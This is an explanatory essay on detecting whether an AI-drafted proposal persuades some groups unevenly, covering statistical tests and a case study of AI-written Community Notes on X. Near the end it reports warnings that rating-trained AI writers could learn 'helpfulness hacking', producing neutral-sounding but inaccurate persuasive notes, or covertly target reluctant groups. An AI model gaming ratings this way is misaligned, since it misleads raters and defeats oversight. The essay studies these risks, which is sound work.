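An explanation that opens with "As a nurse, you know..." will fail with a farmer because it is obviously addressed to someone else. The drafter should therefore tailor its arguments to readers without mentioning their traits. Conversations can't be swapped between readers in this way, because each one responds to a particular person. The examiner can instead give the assistant the profile of someone in the other group, though the assistant may detect the mismatch as the person talks.

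### The objection that no wording is neutral

Critics may object that every statement of a value favours someone, so a plain version is also advocacy. The experiments with party cues support this objection, since people viewed even plain economic figures less favourably when the question mentioned a party they opposed.

But a plain version that isn't neutral doesn't distort the uplift gap as long as its wording affects both groups equally. If the wording raises approval by 5 points in both groups, each group's uplift falls by 5 points and the gap stays the same. Suppose instead that every plain version sounds secular, and this lowers approval by 6 points among religious ratifiers and not at all among others. A draft without that slant would then show an uplift gap of 6 points even if it made no special appeal to religious people.

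Using several plain versions helps detect this problem. If the uplift gap in the second case is 15, 17 and 19 points against three independent versions, the wording of the plain version makes little difference. If it is 2, 17 and 32, the average is the same, but the result reflects the plain versions more than the draft.

Wording may also matter less than critics fear. In *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026), people saw text about gun violence that focused either on general patterns or on particular cases. Average support for gun control afterwards was between 4.06 and 4.11 in every condition, with no significant difference, although the particular cases made people feel worse. But most Americans already have an opinion on gun control, so wording might matter more for an unfamiliar rule about AI.

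### Informing a group and exploiting it

Another objection is that an appeal to one group may tell it something it needs to know. A rule against tracking matters more to people hiding from violent former partners than to most ratifiers, and a draft that explains this could raise that group's approval for a good reason. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) found that information on Medicare and immigration increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes in survey experiments, but real government announcements on the same subjects affected only the people they reached. An uplift gap could therefore mean that one group had more to learn.

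The examiner can test this with an informed plain version, which adds the relevant facts to the commitments as simple statements. In the second case, group A approved the plain version at 50% and the draft at 70%. If the group approves the informed version at 66%, the facts account for 16 of the 20 points, and the drafter has mostly informed the group. If it approves the informed version at 52%, the facts account for 2 points, and the other 18 come from how the draft makes its case.

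The informed version also has to include facts that count against the commitment, such as the chance that a ban on tracking would make missing relatives harder to find. Tailoring informs people if it helps them see what a commitment would mean for them, but it exploits them if it relies on fear, flattery or loyalty, or hides something that would change their vote.

False claims are the easiest form of exploitation to identify, and presentation may matter most for them. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgements of claims presented in different ways, such as with emotional language or an appeal to prestige. Presentation had a statistically significant effect on whether people accepted false claims (P = 0.038) but not true ones (P = 0.23). This doesn't establish that presentation matters more for false claims, because the two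 effects could be similar in size. The effects appeared among people who said they knew the topic well, so a group's expertise may not protect it.

A counter-argument can help test approval that rests on true claims. After the trial vote, the examiner shows a random half of each group the best case against the commitments and asks them to vote again. Readers of the plain version have to see it too, because a good counter-argument reduces support for any text. Suppose group A's approval of the draft falls from 70% to 55% and its approval of the plain version falls from 50% to 47%. Its uplift has dropped from 20 points to 8, so more than half of what the draft gained depended on people not hearing the counter-argument. If both rates fall by 4 points, the uplift stays at 20 points.

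The examiner could ask everyone to vote again after a few weeks to test whether approval lasts once the feeling of reading the draft has passed. In the British experiments, the effect of AI persuasion faded considerably within a month. Readers of the plain version again provide the comparison, since opinions can also shift for other reasons. OpenAI reported that many teams in its grant programme for public input on AI saw opinions change frequently, even from day to day.

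Nobody seems to have tried either test for this purpose, and both can mislead. People forget useful facts as well as flattery, so approval based on good information may also fade. Approval based on group loyalty can survive both a counter-argument and a month's delay. If approval fades, the examiner can show people the informed plain version again. If approval then returns, it probably rested on the facts; if not, it more likely depended on the draft's other appeals.

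## Choosing the groups and testing for uneven persuasion

After a trial vote, the examiner has to decide which groups to compare and whether their uplifts differ by more than chance would produce. The test works best on a few groups that the examiner named before the vote. Even then, the test usually needs more than ten thousand ratifiers to detect a gap of the size that tailoring tends to create.

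### Groups to name before the vote

If an examiner checks enough groups, approval of the draft will look unusually high in some of them by chance. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, describe the fear that researchers will search for subgroups with large effects and report only the extreme ones. Clinical trial protocols therefore have to specify in advance which subgroups the researchers will analyse. The temptation is widespread, because subgroup results are common. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 189 experiments in leading economics journals and found that 76 reported at least one subgroup result.

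The experiments on psychological tailoring suggest grouping a value proposal's ratifiers by moral foundations and political ideology. Age also belongs on the list because the 2024 microtargeting experiment found a single age difference. So do the groups whose votes the drafter most needs under the approval rule, such as those that lean against the proposal when every group has a veto. Someone who hasn't seen any votes may find other groups by reading the draft and noting each passage that seems written for particular readers. If a paragraph explains how a rule protects pensions, for example, this examiner adds retired ratifiers to the list.

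Four or five groups are usually enough, because each extra comparison raises the risk of a false alarm. The examiner should also write down the exact definition of each group. The statistics blog Data Colada suggests that many published differences between groups come from choices made after seeing the results, and gives the mocking example of a researcher who splits people by their father's age after the planned analysis fails. For a trait such as openness, keeping each person's score is better than dividing people into high and low. If the scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median loses about a third of the information about how uplift changes with the trait.

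### The interaction test

To compare two groups, the examiner sorts the ratifiers into four cells: members of group A who read the draft, members of A who read the plain version, and the same two cells for group B. A regression then describes approval in all four:

- approval = b₀ + b₁ × draft + b₂ × group + b₃ × (draft × group)

Here "approval" is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote. "Draft" is 1 for people who read the draft and 0 for people who read the plain version. "Group" is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. The product of "draft" and "group" is therefore 1 only for members of A who read the draft.

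In the second worked case, 65% of group B approved the plain version and 68% approved the draft. In group A, 50% approved the plain version and 70% approved the draft. In the regression, b₀ is B's approval of the plain version, 65 points, and b₁ is B's uplift, 3 points. b₂ is −15 points because A's approval of the plain version was 15 points lower than B's. These three terms add up to a prediction that 53% of A's members will approve the draft, but 70% did. The 17-point difference is b₃, the coefficient on the product, which statisticians call the interaction. It is the uplift gap.

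Statistical software also reports a standard error for b₃, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. The usual test flags a gap when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there is no real gap, that happens 5% of the time.

b₁ is the uplift in group B alone, though it is easy to misread as the draft's average effect. Coding both variables as −½ and +½ makes b₁ the average effect when the groups are of equal size, and leaves b₃ unchanged, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

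An interaction test checks for uneven persuasion by comparing the groups' uplifts directly. Testing each group's uplift separately can wrongly suggest that the draft targeted the group with the significant result. Suppose each cell has 400 people, and the uplift is 8 points in A and 5 points in B. Each uplift has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so A's is significant and B's is not. But the gap is only 3 points, with a standard error of 4.9, so the trial gives no real evidence of a difference. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) simulated this kind of mistake in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*. Separate tests found a significant effect in just one subgroup in 7% to 64% of simulations, depending on the trial. The interaction test produced false positives only at the expected rate.

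The examiner can also check whether a gap comes from the groups' different starting opinions by adding each person's earlier opinion and its product with "draft" to the regression. The coefficient b₃ then compares members of A and B who started with the same opinion. If the gap disappears, the different starting opinions probably explain it.

### How many ratifiers the test needs

The number of people needed in each cell depends on approval (p) and on the size of the gap the examiner wants to detect (g), with both as proportions:

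- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) / g²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level. Adding 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real gap of that size four times out of five. p(1 − p) measures how much individual votes vary, and it is multiplied by 4 because each of the four cells adds its own random error.

With approval near 60%, p(1 − p) is 0.24, so n = 7.53/g². A gap of 10 points requires 7.53/0.01, or about 750 people per cell.

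| Uplift gap | People per cell | Ratifiers in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 750 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 points | 8,400 | 33,500 |
| 2 points | 18,800 | 75,000 |
| 1 point | 75,000 | 300,000 |

Tailoring experiments suggest gaps of one to five points, which would take between 12,000 and 300,000 ratifiers to detect. A company with millions of users could recruit that many, but a citizens' panel could not. Detecting the 17-point gap in the second worked case would take only about 260 people per cell.

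The numbers are high because a difference between two uplifts is noisier than a single uplift and usually smaller. Gelman assumes the difference is half the average effect. For example, a draft might raise approval by 7.5 points in A and 4.5 in B, an average of 6 and a gap of 3. Detecting the average uplift would take about 2,100 ratifiers, and detecting the gap would take 16 times as many. Gelman's assumption suits an untargeted draft better than a heavily targeted one. If the draft won over 8% of A and nobody in B, the gap would be twice the average uplift, and detecting either would take the same number of ratifiers.

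Small groups make the test harder still. If the group makes up a share s of the ratifiers, detecting a gap of g takes 7.53/(s(1 − s)g²) ratifiers in total. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to target just 2% of its simulated users. For a group of that size, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 38,000 ratifiers, of whom about 770 belong to the group. The examiner can reduce the total by recruiting extra members of the group. A test with 1,000 members and about 3,000 other people has the same power, though finding 1,000 members may mean screening 50,000 people.

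Better information about each ratifier also reduces the number of ratifiers needed. If earlier opinions explain 30% of the variation in votes, including them in the regression cuts that number by about 30%.

Small trials also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 1,000 ratifiers and 250 in each cell, the standard error of the gap is 6.2 points, so the test flags only estimates of more than about 12 points in either direction. If the real gap is 3 points, any flagged estimate must be at least four times the real gap or have the wrong sign. The test would flag a gap less than 8% of the time, and about one in ten of those results would point to the wrong group.

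For the same reason, a result that isn't significant doesn't clear the drafter. If the estimated gap in the same trial is zero, the 95% interval runs from 12 points in favour of A to 12 points in favour of B. The examiner should still report that interval, because it rules out a very large gap.

### False alarms from testing many groups

When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If that is true of all twenty traits an examiner compares, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real traits overlap, as age and retirement do, which usually lowers that chance somewhat.

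The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each P value has to be 0.0025 or lower. Holm's version is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It ranks the P values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20 and so on. It then finds the last P value at or below its threshold and flags that group and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest P values out of twenty are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03. Without correction, all five groups would look targeted. Bonferroni and Holm flag only the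 first, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four.

Statisticians disagree about how strictly to correct for multiple tests. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, notes that some researchers consider Bonferroni-type corrections so restrictive that they hide important discoveries. It reports its results both without correction and with Benjamini-Hochberg. For a value proposal, Holm suits the few groups named in advance, because flagging one of them may count against the drafter. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing which groups to examine further.

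A Bonferroni correction for twenty groups makes each test stricter, so detecting a 10-point gap takes about 1,430 people per cell instead of 750. This is another reason to keep the list of groups short.

The examiner can also put all the group products into one regression and test them together. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is useful. The researchers ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X, based on 14 personas, and varied each account's displayed age, gender or location. Averaged across personas, only two of 18 effects on the content shown were significant, and neither survived a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests were significant for all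 six kinds of content. Opposite effects on different personas had probably cancelled out in the averages.

They tested jointly whether every effect was zero. A draft that raised everyone's approval by 5 points would fail that test without favouring anyone, so the examiner has to test whether the uplifts are equal. If only one group in twenty is affected, a joint test also needs well over twice as many ratifiers as a single test of that group for the same power, and it doesn't identify the group.

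### Percentage points and log-odds

The choice of scale can reverse the result. The odds of approval are the number of yes votes for each no vote, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Group | Plain version | Draft | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| B | 90% | 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

The draft raised approval more in group A when measured in percentage points, but more in group B when measured in log-odds, because it halved the share of group B voting no. Logistic regression, which is often used for yes-or-no votes, works in log-odds, so an examiner who relies on the sign of the interaction term could name the wrong group. In a 2017 post on Data Colada, Simonsohn calls it counterintuitive that the sign of an interaction in such a model need not match the sign of its effect on the probability.

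Log-odds account for how little room a group near 100% has to rise. If a text gave both groups the same push of 0.41 in log-odds, group A would go from 50% to 60% and group B only from 90% to 93%. The uplift gap would be 7 points even though the text worked equally well on both. But approval depends on the number of votes, and if the groups are the same size, a 10-point rise in A gains the drafter more votes than a 5-point rise in B.

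Percentage points are therefore the better main measure, with log-odds as a check, provided the examiner settles this before the vote. A finding is more convincing if the same group has the larger uplift on both scales, as in the second worked case, where A's uplift was 20 points (0.85 in log-odds) and B's was 3 points (0.13). If the groups approve the plain version at the same rate, the group with higher approval of the draft always has the larger uplift on both scales.

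No scale helps much when nearly everyone approves the plain version. If a group starts at 97%, its uplift can't exceed 3 points, so a small gap is weak evidence of whether the draft was aimed at it. Asking people to divide a budget between priorities may still allow differences to show.

### Causal forests for groups nobody named

Wager and Athey acknowledge that naming groups in advance can hide strong effects that nobody expected. Their method for finding such effects, the causal forest, uses each ratifier's recorded traits, the text they read and how they voted.

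A forest averages many causal trees, each built from a random subset of the ratifiers. To build a tree, the computer tries every way of dividing its subset in two by a single trait, such as under and over 60, and estimates the uplift on each side. It chooses the division that seems to separate the uplifts best, then divides each side again in the same way. The final groups are the tree's leaves. Averaging the trees gives an estimated uplift for any combination of traits, such as a religious woman of 70 with low openness.

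A tree that uses the same votes to choose its groups and to measure their uplifts will exaggerate the differences between groups, because it picks the divisions where chance has made those differences look largest. "Honest" trees avoid this by using some ratifiers to choose the divisions and others to estimate the uplifts.

That leaves less data for each step. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared the two approaches on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Where effects varied a lot between people, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to be equally accurate. The aim in that study was to predict each individual's effect as accurately as possible. An examiner has more reason to accept needing more data, since exaggerated differences could lead to a false accusation.

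Honesty doesn't protect against very small leaves. A common way of scoring a division, which Hou and Fernández-Loría give, is:

- score = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)² × (uplift₁ − uplift₂)²

Suppose splitting 1,000 ratifiers by age gives two halves with uplifts of 12 and 4 points. The score is 0.25 × 8², or 16. Another split separates 20 people with an uplift of 35 points from 980 with an uplift of 5. It scores 0.0196 × 30², or about 17.6, so the tree uses this split instead. But an uplift measured on 20 people has a standard error of about 22 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

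Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove that this problem can persist in very large samples. Standard trees keep producing lopsided splits even if the true effect is identical for everyone. Their largest errors can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, with or without honesty, while their average error looks small. The estimated uplifts could therefore be accurate for most ratifiers but badly wrong for the one group that stands out.

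Requiring a minimum number of people in each leaf reduces the problem, but it may merge a small targeted group with its neighbours. Wager and Athey provide confidence intervals for a forest's estimates, but these depend on the trees being grown under conditions that standard trees may not meet. Chernozhukov and colleagues add that the guarantees apply only when there are very few traits.

The examiner also has to work out which traits account for a forest's estimates. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) presents a way to break those estimates into contributions from individual traits and combinations of traits. According to the paper, reliable detection requires quite large samples and the method gives no measure of uncertainty, so small datasets can lead to spurious discoveries. A group that a forest finds is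 best treated as a candidate to name in a later trial.

### Sorting ratifiers by predicted uplift

Chernozhukov and colleagues ask an easier question. Instead of estimating the uplift for every combination of traits, they ask whether a model can pick out people who are more persuadable than average. With 10,000 ratifiers, the method works as follows:

1. Randomly divide the ratifiers into two halves of 5,000.
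2. Train any machine-learning model on one half to predict a person's uplift from their traits.
3. Use the model to sort the other half into five groups of 1,000, from lowest to highest predicted uplift.
4. Measure the real uplift in each group.
5. Compare the average traits of the top and bottom groups.

The measured uplifts are called sorted group average treatment effects, or GATES. They remain valid even if the model is poor, because the final comparison uses random assignment and votes that were not used to fit the model. If the uplift is 18 points in the top fifth and 2 points in the bottom fifth, the draft persuaded some identifiable groups much more than others. Step 5 might then show that 60% of the top fifth and 15% of the bottom fifth attend religious services.

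The result depends on how the data are randomly divided. An examiner who tried several divisions could, even unintentionally, choose one that confirmed a suspicion. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure many times, report the median estimate, and adjust the confidence level for the uncertainty that the divisions add. *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"* (2025) praises this approach but proposes an alternative that relies only on random sampling, random assignment and random division of the data. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) develops further theory for combining results from many divisions and applies it to GATES.

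The measured uplifts may not follow the predicted order, and *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) does not assume they will. If the group predicted to be least persuadable has the largest uplift, the model has probably learned noise, or the groups are too small to measure uplift reliably.

Sorting also requires many ratifiers. With 10,000, each fifth of the second half has 500 readers of each text, so a single division has 80% power only to detect gaps of about 12 points or more between the top and bottom fifths. Detecting a 10-point gap requires about 15,000 ratifiers.

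Small targeted groups can go undetected. Suppose the draft has an extra effect of 10 points on 2% of ratifiers, and the model correctly puts all of them in the top fifth. They make up a tenth of that fifth, so they raise its uplift by only one point. Causal forests can in principle isolate such a small group, but they are also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. Neither method can find a group defined by a trait the examiner didn't record, unless a recorded trait correlates with it.

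### Finding the clause that favours a group

A gap in approval of the whole proposal doesn't show which passage caused it. Educational testing addresses a similar problem with a method called differential item functioning. Suppose boys do better than girls of the same overall mathematical ability on one test question about football scores. The question may be measuring knowledge of football as well as mathematics. Comparing pupils of equal ability helps distinguish a fault in the question from a general difference between the groups.

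For a value proposal, the clauses take the place of the questions, and a ratifier's general support for the proposal takes the place of ability. The examiner asks people to vote on each clause and fits a model such as:

- log-odds of approval = person's general support − clause's difficulty + group's adjustment for that clause

A difficult clause is one that few people approve. If a group's adjustment for a clause is clearly above zero, its members approve that clause more often than equally supportive people outside the group. Suppose that, among people with the same general support, 62% of group A and 60% of group B approve a clause in plain wording, while 80% of A and 62% of B approve it in the draft's wording. The adjustment appears mainly with the draft's wording, so the reasons the draft gives for that clause deserve a closer look.

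In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply a related method to AI raters. They asked nine language models ten questions about how hateful each of 5,990 social media comments was. Their statistical model included a score for each comment, a difficulty for each question, a severity for each rater, and an adjustment for every pairing of a language model with one of the 14 groups that the comments targeted. Of these 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 6 at the 5% level or 13 at the 10% level. All nine models labelled comments aimed at Muslims as hateful more readily than their general severity predicted.

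This makes AI raters a risky substitute for the thousands of people a test needs. If a model's standards vary with the group a text mentions, simulated votes could show a gap that comes from the model rather than the draft.

Sachdeva and Boudol also fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at values from human raters before measuring the AI raters. An examiner needs a similar outside reference, because if every clause of the draft flatters group A, A's members will look more supportive in general and no single clause will stand out. The examiner can estimate the clauses' difficulty from readers of the plain version, and people's general support from opinions they gave before the vote.

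A flagged clause may be legitimate. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict differential functioning from the text of 42,180 school test questions. The models explained between 4% and 32% of the variation, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words linked to differential functioning belonged to minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. Similarly, a clause about disability might show a large adjustment among disabled ratifiers because it matters more to them. Comparing the clause with the plain wording again distinguishes this from advocacy.

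### Agreement within and between groups

Two groups can have the same approval rate while their members agree about different things. Measures of agreement between raters can show whether a group votes as a bloc. Prabhakaran and colleagues compare agreement among a group's members with agreement between members and outsiders:

- group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

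An index near 1 means that group membership makes little difference to how much raters agree, and an index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test an index, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and count how often random groups produce a value at least as extreme as the real one.

In one dataset, 104 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Age and gender alone had no significant association with agreement, but some combinations of race and gender did. White men agreed more with one another (0.218) than with others (0.173), giving an index of 1.26. The index for Asian women was 0.54, because they agreed more with others than with one another. Each of these groups had only nine members, and the result for Asian women was not significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

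Applying the index to earlier votes can help an examiner choose groups. A group with a value well below 1 is a poor choice, because a single average describes its members badly. The results for race and gender also suggest adding a few combined groups, such as religious young people, if there are enough ratifiers to test them.

After the trial vote, the examiner can compare a group's index on the draft with its index on the plain version. If the index is 1.0 on the plain version and 1.3 on the draft, the draft may have given the group a shared reason to support or reject the same clauses. To check whether the difference is due to chance, the examiner can shuffle which members of each group are counted as readers of each text.

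This requires votes on several clauses. Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly use Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance from the overall mix of answers. With only one item to vote on, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so alpha is zero however united the group is. For the same reason, a draft that raised a group's approval of every clause equally might barely change the index, although the uplift gap would be large.

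High agreement doesn't show that people are using the rating scale properly. In the experiment by Sachdeva and Boudol, the AI raters agreed strongly about whether comments called for violence, with an alpha of 0.76, but a higher answer to that question did not consistently require a more violent comment. If groups rate a value proposal on a five-point scale, the examiner should check how each group used the options before interpreting its average rating.

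## A real case: AI-written notes rated by people of different politics

Every fact-check in the Community Notes programme on X (formerly Twitter) goes through something close to a ratification vote. Volunteers propose short, sourced notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, which X labels as AI-written and only people can rate. The notes state facts rather than values, but the public ratings show how people of different politics respond to AI-written text that needs their approval.

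### The bridging rule and raters' politics

X doesn't simply count votes. It uses a bridging rule, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with one another. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula behind it:

- predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how favourable ratings are in general, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how much raters of all kinds like this note. The last term accounts for differences in taste, where fᵤ is the rater's position on a scale and fₙ is the note's position on the same scale. An algorithm finds the values that best fit past ratings.

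Nobody asks raters about their politics. People who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends of the scale. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that a rater's position closely matches political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

X publishes a note if iₙ is high enough. Suppose μ and iᵤ add up to 0.5 for every rater, and each rater's political position is either −0.8 (left) or 0.8 (right). Note A has an iₙ of 0.4 and no lean, so everyone rates it 0.9. Note B has an iₙ of 0.1 and leans right by 0.5, so right-leaning raters give it 1.0 and left-leaning raters give it 0.2. If ten right-leaning people rate note B for every left-leaning one, its average is 0.93, higher than note A's. X would still favor note A, because the formula attributes most of note B's support to its lean.

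A political position inferred from ratings is less independent than one taken from a questionnaire. If some people dislike AI-written notes for reasons unrelated to politics, their ratings of those notes could shift their estimated position. Estimating positions from ratings of other notes is safer.

### AI and human notes compared

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, these notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Li and Bakker scored "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. They counted raters below −0.15 as left-leaning, those above 0.15 as right-leaning and the rest as neutral.

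In their grouped model, AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among neutral raters. The advantage was 0.095 among raters on the left (0.003 smaller) and 0.012 among raters on the right (0.086 smaller). The table shows the scores these estimates imply, along with the AI notes' advantage in the raw share of "helpful" ratings.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage | Raw advantage in points |
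|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 | 12.8 |
| Right | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 | 5.7 |

The standard error of the 0.012 is probably about 0.01, so right-leaning raters as a group may have had no preference. The difference between left and right is smaller in the raw shares, perhaps because they count every note equally, even those with few ratings.

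Li and Bakker's main model uses each rater's exact position, f, instead of three groups:

- AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' advantage is largest, at 0.114, slightly left of centre. It falls to zero at f = 0.55 on the right and f = −1.0 on the left, and beyond those points the model predicts that people prefer human notes. At f = 0.8, AI notes score 0.087 lower than human notes, while at f = −0.8 they still score 0.052 higher.

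Li and Bakker write that AI notes received more positive ratings across the political spectrum. This is true of the averages for the three groups but, under their own model, not of strongly right-leaning raters. They do note that the advantage shrinks towards both extremes, and faster on the right. The exception probably covers more than a handful of people. At the edge of the right-leaning group, where f is 0.15, the formula gives an advantage of 0.087. The group could average 0.012 only if many of its ratings came from people near or beyond 0.55.

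The difference between left and right is less certain than the main model suggests. The model estimates it at 8.7 points on a 100-point scale between raters at −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard error of only 0.5. But the model doesn't allow for some notes leaning further left or right than others, so it treats a thousand ratings of one lopsided note as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about AI notes.

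Li and Bakker also ran a regression that accounts for correlation between ratings of the same note. It gives a difference of 12 points, with a standard error of 4.6 and a 95% interval of 3 to 21 points. The P value is about 0.01, although the paper marks the result as significant at the 0.001 level. The difference is probably real, but it could be as small as the one-to-five-point gaps expected from tailoring, or several times larger.

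### Whether the difference is a sign of targeting

Li and Bakker's system had little opportunity to target anyone. One AI model, Grok, searched for evidence, and another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote the note. The instructions were to use sources from the left, centre and right, and to write notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful. The system didn't look up existing notes or ratings.

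It did have one indirect link to the raters, through a filter that X provides for checking drafts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X trained this filter on past ratings to predict whether a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. The filter selects weakly for approval, but it seems unlikely to have been designed to favour one side.

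The pattern would also be a poor strategy. A bridging rule, such as one requiring a majority in every group, gives a drafter the most reason to win over the more reluctant side. Right-leaning raters gave human notes the lowest scores, yet the AI notes improved least on those scores among them.

A text can still appeal unevenly without anyone intending it. It is uncertain whether these AI notes did, because Li and Bakker compared them with human notes and not with a bare correction of the same posts. If a bare correction would have scored 0.80 on the left and 0.69 on the right, the AI notes added about 0.05 on both sides, and the whole difference came from the human notes, which lost support on the left and gained it on the right. If a bare correction would have scored the same as the human notes, the whole difference came from the AI notes. The published ratings fit both explanations equally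 well.

### Sources, topics, timing and choice of raters

The cited sources are a plausible explanation. AI notes cited Reuters more often than human notes did (7.7% against 1.6%), and also the fact-checking site Snopes (3.9% against 0.7%). Human notes more often cited other posts on X (18.7% against 4.2%). Li and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to say that fact-checkers favour one side.

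Li and Bakker tested whether notes that cited particular sites got better ratings, but they assumed each site had the same effect on all raters, so their test can't show whether right-leaning raters marked notes down for citing Reuters. Among the sites that a rating service covered, the AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, and the human notes' sources averaged 3.21. If distrust of these sources explains why the AI notes lost support on the right, they lost it by citing somewhat more reliable outlets rather than through targeted persuasion.

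The choice of posts explains less of the difference between left and right. The AI writer might have corrected more posts that right-leaning people agreed with, and about half of the posts it corrected had no human note. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, the AI notes' raw advantage was 9.2 points among left-leaning raters and 4.8 among right-leaning raters. Limiting the comparison to these posts reduces the difference between the sides from 5.8 points to 4.4, so most of it remains.

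Timing is harder to rule out, because 66% of the human notes on the shared posts came before the AI note, and a person who had already read one correction might find the next less useful. The left-right difference stayed the same when Li and Bakker allowed for the time between a note's publication and its rating, but their data don't show which of two notes a person read first.

Raters also choose which notes to rate, so some right-leaning people might rate only the AI notes that annoy them. Li and Bakker partly address this with 21,978 comparisons in which one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71% of comparisons and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the rest. They report this result for all raters together, so it can't show whether right-leaning people preferred the human notes.

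There are two other possible explanations. Only the AI notes carried a label, so raters who distrust AI might have marked them down regardless of their content. Critics of a note were also more likely to call it unnecessary if an AI had written it (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. If right-leaning people wrote more of the posts containing jokes or opinions, right-leaning raters may have objected to any correction of them, however well written.

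### Writers trained on the ratings

Li and Bakker didn't train their writer on the ratings its notes received, but other developers have begun to train on ratings. Li and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 as "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected iₙ, and training would reinforce whatever raised it.

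*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an earlier system called Supernotes, in which a language model read the existing notes on a post and wrote several candidates. A second model then used predicted ratings to pick the candidate that a simulated jury of diverse raters would be most likely to find helpful. Contributors rated the selected notes as significantly more helpful than the best human notes.

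Li and colleagues warn that a writer trained this way might learn "helpfulness hacking", or producing persuasive notes that sound neutral but are inaccurate. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that AI notes will converge on a bland style that offends nobody.

Rewarding a high iₙ discourages appeals that please one political side and put off the other. But the reward model would need to learn what each type of rater likes, and the writer could then raise its score by persuading the more reluctant side. A small raw gap in approval between the two sides would therefore not rule out targeting.

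X's AI writer, Community Writer, already learns from ratings. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that they trained on what people had previously found helpful.

After the Community Writer submits a note, a separate model checks the note's ratings every 60 seconds, with counts for raters on the left, in the middle and on the right. It deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. An examiner who studied only the surviving notes would probably underestimate how often the drafts divided people, because the model may have deleted the most divisive ones early. Miller and colleagues give no results by raters' politics.

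### Evaluations that leave out one-sided notes

Other evaluations are favourable to AI writers but provide little evidence about uneven appeal. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0% of these notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In Li and Bakker's data, X published 18.0% of human notes but 13.1% of AI notes. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where human notes usually came first and collected more ratings, while R Street counted human notes on any post.

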